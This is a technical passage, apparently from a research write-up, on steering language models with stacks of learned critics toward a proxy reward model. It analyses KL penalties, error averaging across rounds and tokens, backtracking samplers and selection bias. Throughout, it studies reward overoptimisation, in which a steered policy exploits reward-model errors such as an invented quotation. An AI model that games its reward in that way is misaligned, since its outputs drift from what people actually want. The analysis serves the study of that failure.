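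The share of base-policy data needed can be large. Suppose such a loop multiplies the odds of the invented quotation by e² each round, then mixes the result with an equal amount of base-policy data. The quotation would still settle at about 42% of responses, and keeping it rare would take nearly 90% base-policy data. A replacing or pooled stack stays closer to the base policy because it applies a fixed total weight to π_0 itself.

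### Tails and dependence

The Gaussian example relies on reward errors that are rarely extreme and are independent of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues examined both conditions. If errors are independent of gold reward, and both errors and gold reward are light-tailed (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast), weakening the KL penalty raises gold reward without limit, provided gold reward has no upper bound. This agrees with the Gaussian result.

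If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve a very high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from π_0 and no improvement in gold reward. Such a policy behaves like π_0 nearly all the time but very occasionally produces a response with an extremely high proxy reward. Limiting the KL divergence would not rule out these policies.

The evidence on the tails of reward model errors is fairly reassuring. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 Llama responses with Starling, the rewards looked roughly normal, which implies light tails. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the test covered only two reward models.

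Independence is more doubtful, and an example from Kwa and colleagues shows that even a limited departure from it can lose the benefit. Suppose gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores responses more than one standard deviation from the mean without error. For the responses in the middle, its error has mean zero and standard deviation 2. This model is unbiased at every level of quality, yet nearly all of its highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors. Under exponential steering with B = 3, the gold gain is 0.63, compared with 3 for a perfect reward model, and it never exceeds 1 however many critics the developer adds.

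Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation. They expect a reward model's score to lose its connection with quality as optimisation moves responses away from the model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length. The invented quotation has the same structure, since high scores and low quality occur together in responses that π_0 rarely produces.

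### What each construction does

The four kinds of stack differ mainly in how they affect B and critic error. The last column of this table uses the Gaussian example with four critics, β = 1 and all variances equal to 1. Gold gain equals B in that example, so it is 4 for the summed stack and 1 for the others.

| Stack | Total weight | Reward error | Critic error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
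| Summed | Grows as βK | Full share of the signal; its push grows with K | Relative size shrinks as 1/√K | 18 |
| Replacing | Stays at β | Full share; constant push | Only the newest critic's, at full size | 1.5 |
| Residual | Stays at β | Full share once the fit is complete; constant push after that | The newest correction's, if the developer doesn't shrink corrections | 1.5 |
| Pooled (average) | Stays at β | Full share; constant push | Shrinks as 1/√K | 1.125 |

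The averaged stack is a summed stack with β divided by K, so the two give the same policy at the same total weight B. The full benefit of averaging critic errors is therefore available without increasing B. The replacing stack does not average critics, so its tenth critic is no better than its first unless the later data are better.

In a residual stack, the first critic outputs r̂ + ε_1. The second trains on the residual, −ε_1, and outputs −ε_1 + ε_2, where ε_2 is its own error. The sum is r̂ + ε_2, so the second critic's error replaces the first's. The stack improves only if the new error is smaller, because the residual is easier to learn than the original target. If the developer adds only a tenth of every correction and the new errors are independent and equally large, their combined variance settles at 1/19 of a single critic's, but the stack takes more rounds to learn r̂.

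The table assumes that critics capture r and e equally well. A simple critic may learn broad features of quality first. A residual stack would then add the reward model's more idiosyncratic mistakes in later rounds, and the share of reward error would rise until the stack fully fits the reward model and has the same share of error.

Taking the lowest of the critics' scores reduces noise less than averaging them does, at least when all the critics are equally noisy everywhere. The lowest of four independent normal errors has about half the variance of a single one, while their average has a quarter. The case for using the lowest score is that critics may disagree most on unfamiliar responses, so the rule penalises those responses. That can catch critic errors, but not an invented quotation that every critic has correctly learned to score highly because the reward model does.

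The total weight of a summed stack can also be bounded. *StaQ* shrinks the weight of each old critic by a constant factor every round. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight never exceeds ten times that of the newest critic. However, this also limits the noise reduction from averaging to about what 19 equally weighted critics would give. The tradeoff seems worthwhile if reward error is the main concern, because going from 19 critics to infinitely many would remove very little additional noise.

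### Where the simple case may fail

The 1/√K rule holds only if critic errors are independent between rounds. If every pair of critics has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average error falls toward ρσ_ε² as K grows, not toward zero. With ρ = 0.5 in the Gaussian example, the gain at 8 nats can't exceed 2.53 however many critics are used, compared with 2.83 for independent errors. Critic error that repeats every round has the same effect as reward error, even though it doesn't come from the reward model.

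In practice, the critics' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. *StaQ* notes that developers often start each new critic from the previous one's network and train it on overlapping data. The paper tested whether errors still cancel on small control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, where the exact values can be computed. After enough rounds, the largest error in the weighted average of past critics was smaller than the largest error in the newest critic. The errors in these tasks were therefore not fully correlated, but this result is only weak evidence of how much cancellation to expect in a language model.

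Treating a response as a single choice is a larger simplification. When a response involves hundreds of token choices, the critics in a summed stack no longer share a target. Theorems about mirror descent, a family of methods that update a policy by adding value functions in the exponent, address how errors accumulate in that case. A mistake about an early token can also affect everything after it.

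The calculation also assumes that all critics are equally accurate on all responses. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear only about three times in a training set of 32,000 base-policy responses, the smallest of the three sizes at which Han and colleagues measured critic error. The first critic might not learn the exploit's inflated score at all, which would delay the takeover. Once steering makes the exploit more common, later critics have plenty of examples from which to learn that score, so training on selected responses could either hinder or help the takeover.

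Finally, e is the same in every round only because the same reward model labels every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies a loop that collects new preferences and trains a new reward model each time. If the new models make different mistakes, part of the reward error can average out, as critic error does. Any mistakes they repeat still get the full weight B.

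## Critic errors across rounds and along a response

The one-step calculation left out two complications. Critics from different rounds have different targets, and a mistake about one token can affect later ones. Research on the effect of many rounds comes mostly from games and control problems, while research on the effect of response length is newer and deals with language models directly.

### A penalty for moving away from the last policy

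Policy mirror descent changes a policy a little at a time. In each round, the new policy maximises the newest critic's predictions minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. An optional second penalty keeps it near a fixed policy, such as π_0. If q_k stands for critic k's scores for the possible next tokens, the new policy π_{k+1} is the π with the highest

(average of q_k under π) − τ · KL(π from π_0) − η · KL(π from π_k),

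where τ and η set the strengths of the two penalties. Let ξ_k be log(π_k/π_0), the exponent that steering has added to the base policy so far. Setting the derivative to zero for each token gives, apart from a constant that disappears in rescaling,

q_k − τξ_{k+1} − η(ξ_{k+1} − ξ_k) = 0.

Solving for the new exponent gives

ξ_{k+1} = dξ_k + αq_k, with d = η/(η + τ) and α = 1/(η + τ).

Each round therefore shrinks the old exponent by the factor d and adds the new critic with weight α. Over many rounds, the exponent becomes α(q_k + dq_{k−1} + d²q_{k−2} + …), a weighted sum of all past critics. The policy is π_0 multiplied by the exponential of this sum and rescaled to add up to 1.

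Replacing and summed stacks are special cases. Without a penalty for leaving the previous policy (η = 0), d is zero and only the newest critic counts, as in a replacing stack. Without a penalty for leaving π_0 (τ = 0), d is one and every critic keeps its full weight, as in a summed stack with β = 1/η. When both penalties apply, older critics gradually lose weight and the total weight B approaches α/(1 − d) = 1/τ, which doesn't depend on η. For a given τ, a larger η spreads the total weight over more critics.

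*StaQ* uses this update with a uniform policy in place of π_0. Its β denotes the decay factor d and is unrelated to the steering weight β.

### The size of the average error

The central theorem about these sums comes from Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*. It concerns value iteration, in which each critic learns to predict the next reward plus the previous critic's estimate of everything after it. For the case τ = 0, Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, give the bound as

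shortfall after k rounds ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [ ‖(ε_1 + … + ε_k)/k‖ + (2q_max + ηγ log|A|)/k ].

The shortfall is the largest gap, over all situations, between the best achievable value and the current policy's value. The discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The double bars mean the largest absolute value over all situations and actions. The last term contains the highest value any critic can assign, q_max, and the number of available actions, |A|, and it shrinks as 1/k regardless of the critics' errors.

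The bound depends on the size of the critics' average error, so opposite errors can cancel. If one critic overrates a token by 1 and the next underrates it by 1, their average error is 0, even though each is off by 1. Earlier bounds for value iteration added up the sizes of the errors, so opposite errors could not cancel. Those bounds also grew with the square of the horizon, while this one grows in proportion to it. With γ = 0.99, the factor is about 10,000 in the earlier bounds and about 100 in this one.

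This supports the claim that stacking averages out critic error. But the ε_j are errors relative to the reward in the labels, which here is r̂, so the bound doesn't cover error in r̂ itself, and averaging doesn't reduce that error. Also, with τ = 0 nothing keeps the stack close to π_0, so the comparison policy in the theorem is the one with the highest proxy reward of all.

Politex, a summed stack from the same period, has a guarantee of another kind. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *POLITEX*, run each policy for a phase of fixed length, estimate its value function from the data, and choose the next policy by

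π_{i+1}(action) ∝ exp(−η · (Q_1 + … + Q_i)).

The minus sign appears because the Q_j predict costs rather than rewards, and η is now a learning rate. The proof treats each situation as a separate forecasting problem in which each action is an expert. Weighting experts by the exponential of their past record does nearly as well as always following the best one, however those records arise. With exact value functions, a policy picked at random from the first n therefore has an average cost within a constant times q_max · √(log|A|/n) of the optimum.

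With estimated value functions, the result concerns regret, the total extra cost over T steps compared with a fixed reference policy. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most

√m · T^(3/4) + ε_0 · T,

where m is the number of features the value function uses, and ε_0 is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the features can't represent the true values. The exponent 3/4 reflects a compromise between long phases, which make each critic more accurate, and short phases, which allow more updates. For a million steps, it corresponds to about 1,000 phases of 1,000 steps. Dividing by T gives the extra cost per step, √m/T^(1/4) + ε_0. Running the algorithm 16 times longer halves the first part and leaves ε_0 where it was.

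This guarantee is weaker than Vieillard and colleagues' in one respect. The proof bounds the size of each critic's error and adds those sizes up, so it doesn't account for errors cancelling. Estimation noise shrinks in the bound only because longer phases supply more data. But the bound counts errors only in situations that the reference policy visits, which is more realistic than using the largest error anywhere.

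The noise bound also requires every policy in the sequence to try a wide enough range of actions. *Exploration-Enhanced Politex* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Lazić and colleagues, 2019) describes this assumption as often unrealistic. The assumption looks doubtful for a heavily steered language model, which rarely writes tokens its critics have rated poorly.

### Keeping the last M critics

*StaQ* analyses the version with both penalties, where old critics fade. Define the faded average of the errors up to round j as

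E_j = (1 − d)(ε_j + dε_{j−1} + d²ε_{j−2} + …).

Theorem 4.2 in the paper, again for value iteration, bounds how far τξ_{k+1}, the values implied by the current exponent, can be from the optimal values Q*:

‖Q* − τξ_{k+1}‖ ≤ γ^(k+1)‖Q*‖ + R · Σ γ^i d^(k−i) + Σ γ^i ‖E_{k−i}‖.

Both sums run from i = 0 to k, and R is a constant that depends on the largest possible reward and the number of actions. The first term is the starting error, which fades at the usual rate for value iteration. The next term also vanishes, but slowly when d is near one, because the influence of the starting policy has to fade. The last term is the error floor, which may never vanish and depends on averaged errors rather than individual ones.

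A larger η therefore lowers the floor if errors cancel, but it also slows convergence. The table shows this tradeoff for independent errors of equal size, after enough rounds for the weights to settle.

| Decay factor d | Equivalent number of equally weighted critics | Averaged error, relative to one critic's | Rounds until the factor d^k falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 58% | 7 |
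| 0.9 | 19 | 23% | 44 |
| 0.971 | 68 | 12% | 156 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 7% | 459 |

The published language-model experiments with repeated critics stopped after two or three rounds. With d = 0.9, a stack reaches only 27% of its final total weight after three rounds. A developer would have to choose a smaller d to get a usable policy that early, and would lose much of the averaging.

Stacks of language-model critics are closer to policy iteration than to value iteration, since each critic learns the value of the whole current policy from finished responses. *StaQ* extends the theorem to policy iteration. The bound keeps its form, but E_j gains a term for rounds in which critic error makes the policy worse. The possible damage in a round depends on the critic's error and on how far the policy moves in response. A critic does harm only if it overrates a bad token relative to a good one, since overrating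 every next token by the same amount doesn't move the policy. In an earlier analysis that assumed a uniform worst-case error in every round, the best choice was η = 0. Averaging looks useful only in an analysis that tracks the direction of errors.

Storing every past critic soon becomes impractical, so *StaQ* keeps only the last M and rescales their weights to total 1/τ. Deleting the oldest critic changes the policy slightly, but the change shrinks exponentially as M grows. The convergence proof requires a large M, for example at least 538 critics when γ = 0.99 and d = 0.971.

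In experiments, fewer critics were enough. The main tests used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 random seeds per game and up to 5 million game steps. The program added a critic every 5,000 steps, so keeping M = 1,000 critics meant never deleting one. With M = 1, learning was sometimes unstable and performance could collapse. Performance improved almost steadily as M grew. With M = 100 it matched the never-delete version on most games, and with M = 300 it was practically indistinguishable from that version on all five.

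The total weight is 1/τ for every M, so a larger total weight cannot explain the improvement. This experiment therefore isolates the effect of depth better than any of the language-model experiments. However, a policy built from 300 critics also changes more slowly than one built from a single critic, which may stabilise learning even if no errors cancel.

A deep stack added little training time in these games. On Space Invaders, training took 9.6 hours with one critic and 10.5 hours with 300. The difference was small because the networks were small enough to run together on one graphics card, which would be harder with billion-parameter critics.

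### A direct test of cancellation

*StaQ* tested whether critic errors cancel using Pendulum and MountainCar, two control problems whose exact values can be computed. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. In each round, *StaQ* trained a neural network for 5,000 gradient steps and subtracted the exact values from its output to get its error at every state and action. It then subtracted the newest critic's largest error from the largest error in the weighted average of the last M critics, so a negative result means that averaging helped. *StaQ* used η = 1 and τ = 0.03, which made d 0.971, and repeated the experiment with 50 seeds.

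The difference became negative over the rounds, even though each network learned from targets built on the previous one. But the test checked only whether averaging helps at all, not how close it comes to the ideal case of fully independent errors, which would have shrunk to about an eighth of their size, according to the table.

MountainCar also showed that averaging critics removes disagreement between them but can't supply information that they all lack. *StaQ* failed to learn this task in a supplementary comparison on classic control tasks, where the program had to find rewards for itself. Its starting policy chose actions uniformly at random, and such a policy never reached a reward in 5 million steps, so none of its critics predicted a benefit from any action. When the experimenters made the program repeat each action for several steps, it reached the goal and learned a good policy.

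### Errors that repeat or come in bursts

The average error shrinks towards zero if the errors behave like martingale differences, meaning that the expected error in round k + 1 is zero given everything that happened up to round k. The errors need not be independent, and their size may depend on earlier rounds, but it should be impossible to predict from past critics whether the next one will overrate or underrate a given token.

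Critic errors are unlikely to be independent across rounds, because reused networks and overlapping data carry mistakes from one critic to the next. If errors in neighbouring rounds have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, averaging with d = 0.971 reduces the error to about 47% of its original size, compared with 12% for independent errors. More rounds and a larger d would still remove these correlated errors eventually, but not a mistake that every critic makes because the architecture can't represent the right answer. That shared mistake is the ε_0 in the Politex bound.

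Starting each critic from fresh weights and collecting new responses would bring the errors closer to the ideal condition. However, each critic would need more training and might be less accurate. That is worthwhile only if the weight is spread across many critics.

Kitamura and colleagues address errors that come in bursts. In their example, the critic is exact in 99 rounds out of 100, and in the other round its error is a random number between 0 and 100. These errors are never negative, so they can't cancel, and their long-run average is 0.5. In small mazes with errors of this kind, a light penalty for changing the policy led to oscillation, while a heavy one led to the best policy but took much longer.

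Their method, Geometric Value Iteration, sets the penalty separately in each round:

λ_k = max(α_1‖ε_k‖, α_2λ_{k−1}), with α_2 slightly below one.

Critic k has weight 1/λ_k in the sum. A large error immediately raises the penalty λ_k, so that critic gets little weight. The penalty then decays gradually, which stops the weights from jumping back up. The bound has the same form as in the averaging theorem, but with a weighted average of the errors.

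Suppose the bad round always has an error of 50 and α_2 is 0.95. Equal weights give an average error of 0.5, while the rule reduces it to about 0.016. The bound also adds a penalty for every change in the weights, which in this example settles at about a tenth of q_max. Reweighting therefore helps when the errors in the bad rounds are large enough to outweigh this penalty.

In practice, ε_k is unknown, so Kitamura and colleagues estimate it from the largest difference between a critic's prediction and its training target in recent batches. With this estimate, their deep-learning version learned stably on classic control tasks even without a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that such methods normally need.

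A developer could apply the same idea to a language model by comparing each critic's predictions with reward-model scores on new responses and giving less weight to inaccurate critics. But a critic that has perfectly learned the reward model's mistakes would match those scores, so it would get the highest weight.

### One network in place of the stack

Running many critics per token takes a lot of compute, and *POLICY AS DATA* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026) replaces them with a single network. In each round, the method stores the policy's actions along with the current critic's estimates of how much better each action was than the policy's average. It then fits one network to the estimates from all recent rounds. When several critics have produced estimates for the same situation, the fit tends towards their average, so the network approximates a stack of critics.

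With one type of estimate, the method beat PPO on six of eight simulated robotics tasks and eight of twelve Atari games. Peng and colleagues also point out that a longer memory reduces noise but keeps estimates for policies no longer in use. This trade-off applies to stacks as well.

Such outdated estimates differ from noise because they can all err in the same direction. In the earlier example with a routine and an ambitious start, the first critic gave the ambitious start a value of 0.05, which was correct for π_0 but far too low once steering had improved the later choice. Including that critic in an average adds a known downward bias. The average should therefore discount old critics quickly when the stack is improving quickly, but it can keep them longer once the stack has almost settled.

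### How errors multiply over tokens

Suppose a developer wants responses with probability proportional to π_0(response) · exp(B · r̂(response)). For a partial response s, let W(s) be the average of exp(B · r̂) over π_0's completions of s. This is the exact solution met earlier, before taking the logarithm. The right probability for the next token is then

π_0(token) · W(s + token) / W(s).

The token probabilities need no rescaling, because W(s) is the average of W(s + token) over π_0's next tokens. When we multiply them along a whole response, each intermediate W cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves π_0(response) · exp(B · r̂(response)), divided by a constant.

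With an imperfect critic, the cancellation fails. The sampler has to rescale at every token, and the rescaling factor no longer matches the critic's score for the text so far. This leaves a small discrepancy each time, and the discrepancies multiply. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows with a simple example how much damage this can do.

In the example, a model writes strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, choosing each letter with equal probability, and the reward rules out any string that contains *c*. With an exact critic, the sampler would pick *a* and *b* equally often. The imperfect critic overrates partial strings that end in *a* by a small fraction and is otherwise exact. If that fraction is 10%, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

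Hardly anyone would notice the effect in a short string. Over 10,000 letters, the steered model writes about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, when chance variation is only about 50. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance from the right distribution grows at least in proportion to the error times √H, where H is the length, until it reaches a constant level.

The table extends the example to a summed stack in which several critics share the mistake. It gives the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

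| Length of string | One critic | Four summed critics | Ten summed critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.997 | over 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

With ten critics, the results for strings of 100 letters are as bad as those for strings of 10,000 letters with one critic. If the developer averaged the critics instead of adding them, every column would match the first, because averaging identical errors leaves the error unchanged.

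Rohatgi and colleagues give another example in which adding critics changes nothing. A model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the reward is the share of ones. The critic's scores are accurate but one token late, so they reflect the text before the latest token. Both options for the next token therefore get the same score, and the steered model behaves exactly like the base model. More critics with the same delay would give the same scores. Such delays can arise when the quality of a choice becomes clear only later in the text.

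### Depth and length together

Let 1 + δ be the largest factor by which one critic's error can distort the probability of a token. If K summed critics all make the same mistake, the factor is (1 + δ)^K per token. If the mistake also points the same way at each of H tokens, the probability of the response is off by as much as

(1 + δ)^(KH).

With δ = 1% and 500 tokens, one critic can distort a response's probability by a factor of about 145, and four can distort it by a factor of about 440 million. Factors this large require every error to favour the same response, and that response must start out very rare because no probability can exceed one.

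At the other extreme, all errors are independent across critics and tokens. The logarithms of the factors then partly cancel, and their typical total grows as √(KH) instead of KH. With the same 1% errors, the typical distortion is a factor of about 1.25 for one critic, 1.56 for four summed critics, and 1.12 for four averaged critics.

Real critics will be somewhere in between. A critic's errors on neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, because the texts it reads are almost identical. A bias toward some phrase or format could also persist through a whole response. Response length may therefore matter as much as stack depth, and a test on one-sentence answers would be weak evidence about answers of several pages.

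By contrast, Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors are not amplified over tokens if the critic is consistent, meaning that it is the exact value function for some other target. A critic that perfectly predicts r̂, including the reward model's mistakes, is the exact value function for r̂. The W's in the middle cancel as before, so reward error distorts the response's probability by a factor of exp(B · e), apart from rescaling. This factor grows when further critics raise B, but it grows with length only if e does, as with a reward model that overrates long answers.

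Consistency may also explain an empirical finding that Rohatgi and colleagues discuss. Critics that are consistent by construction seem to steer generation token by token better than critics trained by regression on scores, even though the consistent ones may be harder to learn.

### Going back a token

Token-by-token steering can't undo a choice. The sampler that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), can erase its latest token. It treats all partial responses as a tree, with the empty response at the root and finished responses at the leaves, and wanders through it at random. If V(s) is the critic's estimate of W(s), a sampler at s can move

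- forward to s plus a token, with weight π_0(token) · V(s + token); or
- back to s without its last token, with weight V(s).

It rescales these weights into probabilities, and half the time it stays where it is, which ensures that the walk converges. For finished responses, it replaces V with the exact target exp(B · r̂), which the developer can calculate by running the reward model.

This works because, in the long run, the walk moves from s to s + token exactly as often as it moves back. Both frequencies are proportional to π_0(s + token) · V(s + token), where π_0(s + token) is the probability of the whole partial response. A finished response has only one neighbour, so the walk visits it in proportion to π_0(response) · exp(B · r̂(response)), which is the desired distribution. The critic's scores for unfinished text do not appear in that expression, so their errors change how long the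 walk takes but not the distribution of finished responses.

With the delayed critic, going back helps because the walk can still remove a bad token after the critic sees it. When the latest token is a zero, the continuations score lower than the text as the critic saw it one token earlier. When the walk moves, it goes back about 65% of the time after a zero and 41% after a one.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the true W, the walk needs a number of steps proportional to H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴, up to logarithmic factors, to get arbitrarily close to the desired distribution. If the walk stops at an unfinished response, the developer runs it again, and with these repeats the total number of steps grows as H³. Their variant reduces this to H², but a 1,000-token response still takes a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary steering.

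If every critic in a summed stack estimates its own round's version of W to within a factor of 1 + δ, the product of the K estimates is within a factor of (1 + δ)^K of the correct value for the total weight. The result above implies that running VGB on that product would multiply the number of steps by at most (1 + δ)^(4K), and this exponent does not depend on response length. For ten critics with 10% errors, the bound is about 45. Critic errors would then increase computing time instead of distorting responses.

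But VGB samples accurately from a distribution that includes e. A less accurate sampler might miss some of the responses that the reward model overrates, whereas VGB would produce them as often as exp(B · r̂) implies.

### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues used a reward of 0 or 1 that a program could check in all their experiments, which isolates critic error. None of the experiments used a stack or a learned reward model. The main comparison was between VGB and token-by-token steering by the same critic.

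With a trained critic on the task with the letters a, b and c, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than ordinary steering did, and its advantage grew with the length of the string. In another artificial task, the value was easy to learn at some positions and very hard at others, so the critic often became informative only late in the response. VGB still found correct responses in less time than ordinary steering, even though it backtracks, and its advantage again grew with length.

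They also trained a small language model to write balanced brackets, using mostly square ones, and then had it complete an unusual opening of 16 round brackets. They compared VGB with methods that sample several candidate blocks of text and use the critic's scores to choose one. Across many settings for block length and number of candidates, none of these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

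They used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to generate test cases for a Python function. Both samplers used the exact reward at the end, so the experiment tested whether the correct responses had the right mixture. VGB came closer to the right mixture of test-case lengths, with an error of 69.8 against the other sampler's 92.2, and the two did about equally well on the types of object the test cases contained. In a final experiment, they generated 32-token sentences without the letter e, using a crude formula in place of a trained critic. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent over a wide range of settings.

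These results support the theory, but the language tasks used bracket strings and sentences of only 32 tokens. Most of the benefits also required extra computation. For speed, the experimenters stopped each walk at the first finished response it reached. The proofs don't cover this shortcut, and it can bias the results.

The guarantees also depend on how critic accuracy is measured. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for critics that are accurate only on average, provided the average is over responses from the desired steered distribution. VGB then gives most of those responses a probability not too far below the correct one, although the number of steps grows as H⁵. If the average is over responses from π_0, no efficient sampler can have a useful guarantee. A bound on the mean squared error of the critic's predictions is not enough either. Yet developers usually train and check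 a first critic by its squared error on responses from π_0. A critic can do well on that check and still make large errors on the text that the steered model will write.

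## Training critics on data that earlier critics selected

When a critic trained on responses from π_0 makes large errors on steered text, the obvious remedy is to train the next critic on that text. The new critic then learns from the kind of text the steered policy now produces. But the old critic helped select that text, partly through its own errors, so responses it overrated are overrepresented. How much harm this does depends mainly on where the labels come from.

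### Filling gaps in the data

The first critic's mistake raised the share of responses that open with "Picture" from 1% to about two thirds. Suppose each round has 1,000 responses, and the proxy rewards of those that open with "Picture" have a standard deviation of 1. The first critic had about ten examples of this opening, and an average of ten such scores is typically off by about 0.32. The second critic has about 670 examples, which reduces the typical error to 0.04.

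Zhou and colleagues based Q♯'s data collection on DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning algorithm. In DAgger, the learner acts, an expert labels the situations the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. Otherwise, the learner would train only on situations an expert would reach and wouldn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

The second round of Q♯ added only about one percentage point of accuracy. Within a single round, Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH by training on every partial response after the point where π_0 took over, instead of only the first. So for these tasks, getting more training examples from each response helped more than collecting responses from a steered policy. Coverage probably matters more for a stack that moves further from π_0.

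Some gaps in coverage remain after any number of rounds. Liu and colleagues point out that their method searches among the likely outputs of π_0, so it can't discover good responses entirely outside them.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection also distorts the scores of the selected items. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies people who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favours options with overestimated values as well as good options.

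The simplest case in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options that are all worth 0, with independent, normally distributed estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler published a correction the following year, with new figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first published. With a spacing of 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The curse is therefore worst among options of similar quality. Responses in later rounds of a stack may often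 be this similar, because earlier rounds have already removed the clearly bad ones.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shifts each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and shifts noisier estimates further.

### The best of 16 responses

Suppose a developer samples 16 responses to a prompt and keeps the one that a critic scores highest. Across responses, gold reward and reward error each have a variance of 0.5, and critic error has a variance of 1. All three are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

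The critic's score is their sum, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner an expected score of 1.77 · 1.41 = 2.50. Because the parts are normal and independent, each contributes in proportion to its variance:

- critic error: 1.25
- reward error: 0.62
- gold reward: 0.62

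When the reward model scores the winner, the score averages 1.25, half of what the critic predicted. A second critic trained on the new score learns this lower figure. But the score still includes 0.62 of reward error, which relabelling doesn't remove. The reward error averaged zero across the responses before selection, whereas the second critic trains on responses that the reward model overrates by 0.62 on average.

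Smith and Winkler's remedy has the same limit here. The developer can compare the critic's scores with the reward model's and find that halving the former would correctly predict the latter. Predicting gold reward would require dividing the critic's scores by four, but nobody can find that factor from reward-model scores, however many they collect.

Relabelling works in this example because the critic selects the responses and the reward model scores them. A developer might instead use the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses and train the critic only on the winners. Suppose all 16 responses share an opening, and the proxy rewards for completions of that opening are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner scores 1.77 on average, so a critic trained only on winners would assign the opening a value of 1.77. That value is correct for a policy that always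 takes the best of 16, but much too high for one that samples a single response. Training on all 16 scored responses avoids the problem.

### Fresh scores and inherited targets

A critic can also train on targets that contain another critic's predictions, or its own earlier ones. Reinforcement learning researchers call this bootstrapping. Q-learning is the classic case. After each action, it moves its estimate of that action's value towards

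reward + γ · (highest estimated value among the next actions).

Taking the highest of several noisy estimates causes the optimizer's curse, better known in reinforcement learning as maximisation bias. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes how it spreads. Suppose all the next actions are equally good. Some of their estimates will be too high by chance, so the highest one exceeds the true value. The target for the previous action includes this excess, and that action's inflated estimate then enters the target for the action before it.

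*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed how large overestimates can get in a simulation of roulette. The player could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing for a reward of $0. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 under one learning-rate schedule and at almost $10 under another. The discount factor γ was 0.95, so an overestimate of $1 that recurs at every step can build up to $20.

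More experience reduces the bias only slowly. For a similar game with k actions, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the expected overestimate after n episodes is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Halving this lower bound takes four times as many episodes.

The critics in Q♯ and in Iterative Value Refinement don't inherit errors in this way, because they train on the scores of finished responses. In the best-of-16 example, such a critic's target for the winner averages 1.25, whereas a critic trained on its predecessor's predictions would have a target of 2.50.

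TD(λ), which Han and colleagues used for Value Augmented Sampling, lies between these extremes. If 100 tokens remain, the final score makes up about 0.6% of the target when λ is 0.95, and about 37% when λ is 0.99. The rest consists of the critic's predictions for later tokens. This was fairly safe with a single critic, since all the text came from π_0, which doesn't choose tokens by their critic scores. A second round would be riskier because the text would come from a steered policy, which favours tokens that the last critic overrated. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) notes that optimising a policy against noisy value estimates creates the same upward bias as taking their maximum.

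Inherited errors can fade if training keeps adding fresh responses, because corrected values spread backward from the ends of the responses. The errors are more persistent when every round reuses the same data. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) calls this "iterative error exploitation", in which each new policy chooses overestimated actions and the next evaluation spreads the overestimates to earlier situations. In a small gridworld example, the policy after one round of improvement was better than all later ones.

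Offline methods are subject to this kind of compounding because they can't collect more data. A developer with a reward model can generate and score new responses at any time, so a stack can largely avoid it. Training every critic on the first round's responses would save money but give up that advantage.

### A second opinion from another critic

Van Hasselt's solution, double Q-learning, keeps two value functions, A and B, and trains them on separate experience. To update A, the algorithm picks the next action that A rates highest but uses B's estimate of its value. B's errors didn't influence the choice, so B doesn't tend to overrate the chosen action. The method can underestimate instead, because the action A rates highest isn't always the best one. In the roulette game, its estimates approached the true values much faster than Q-learning's did.

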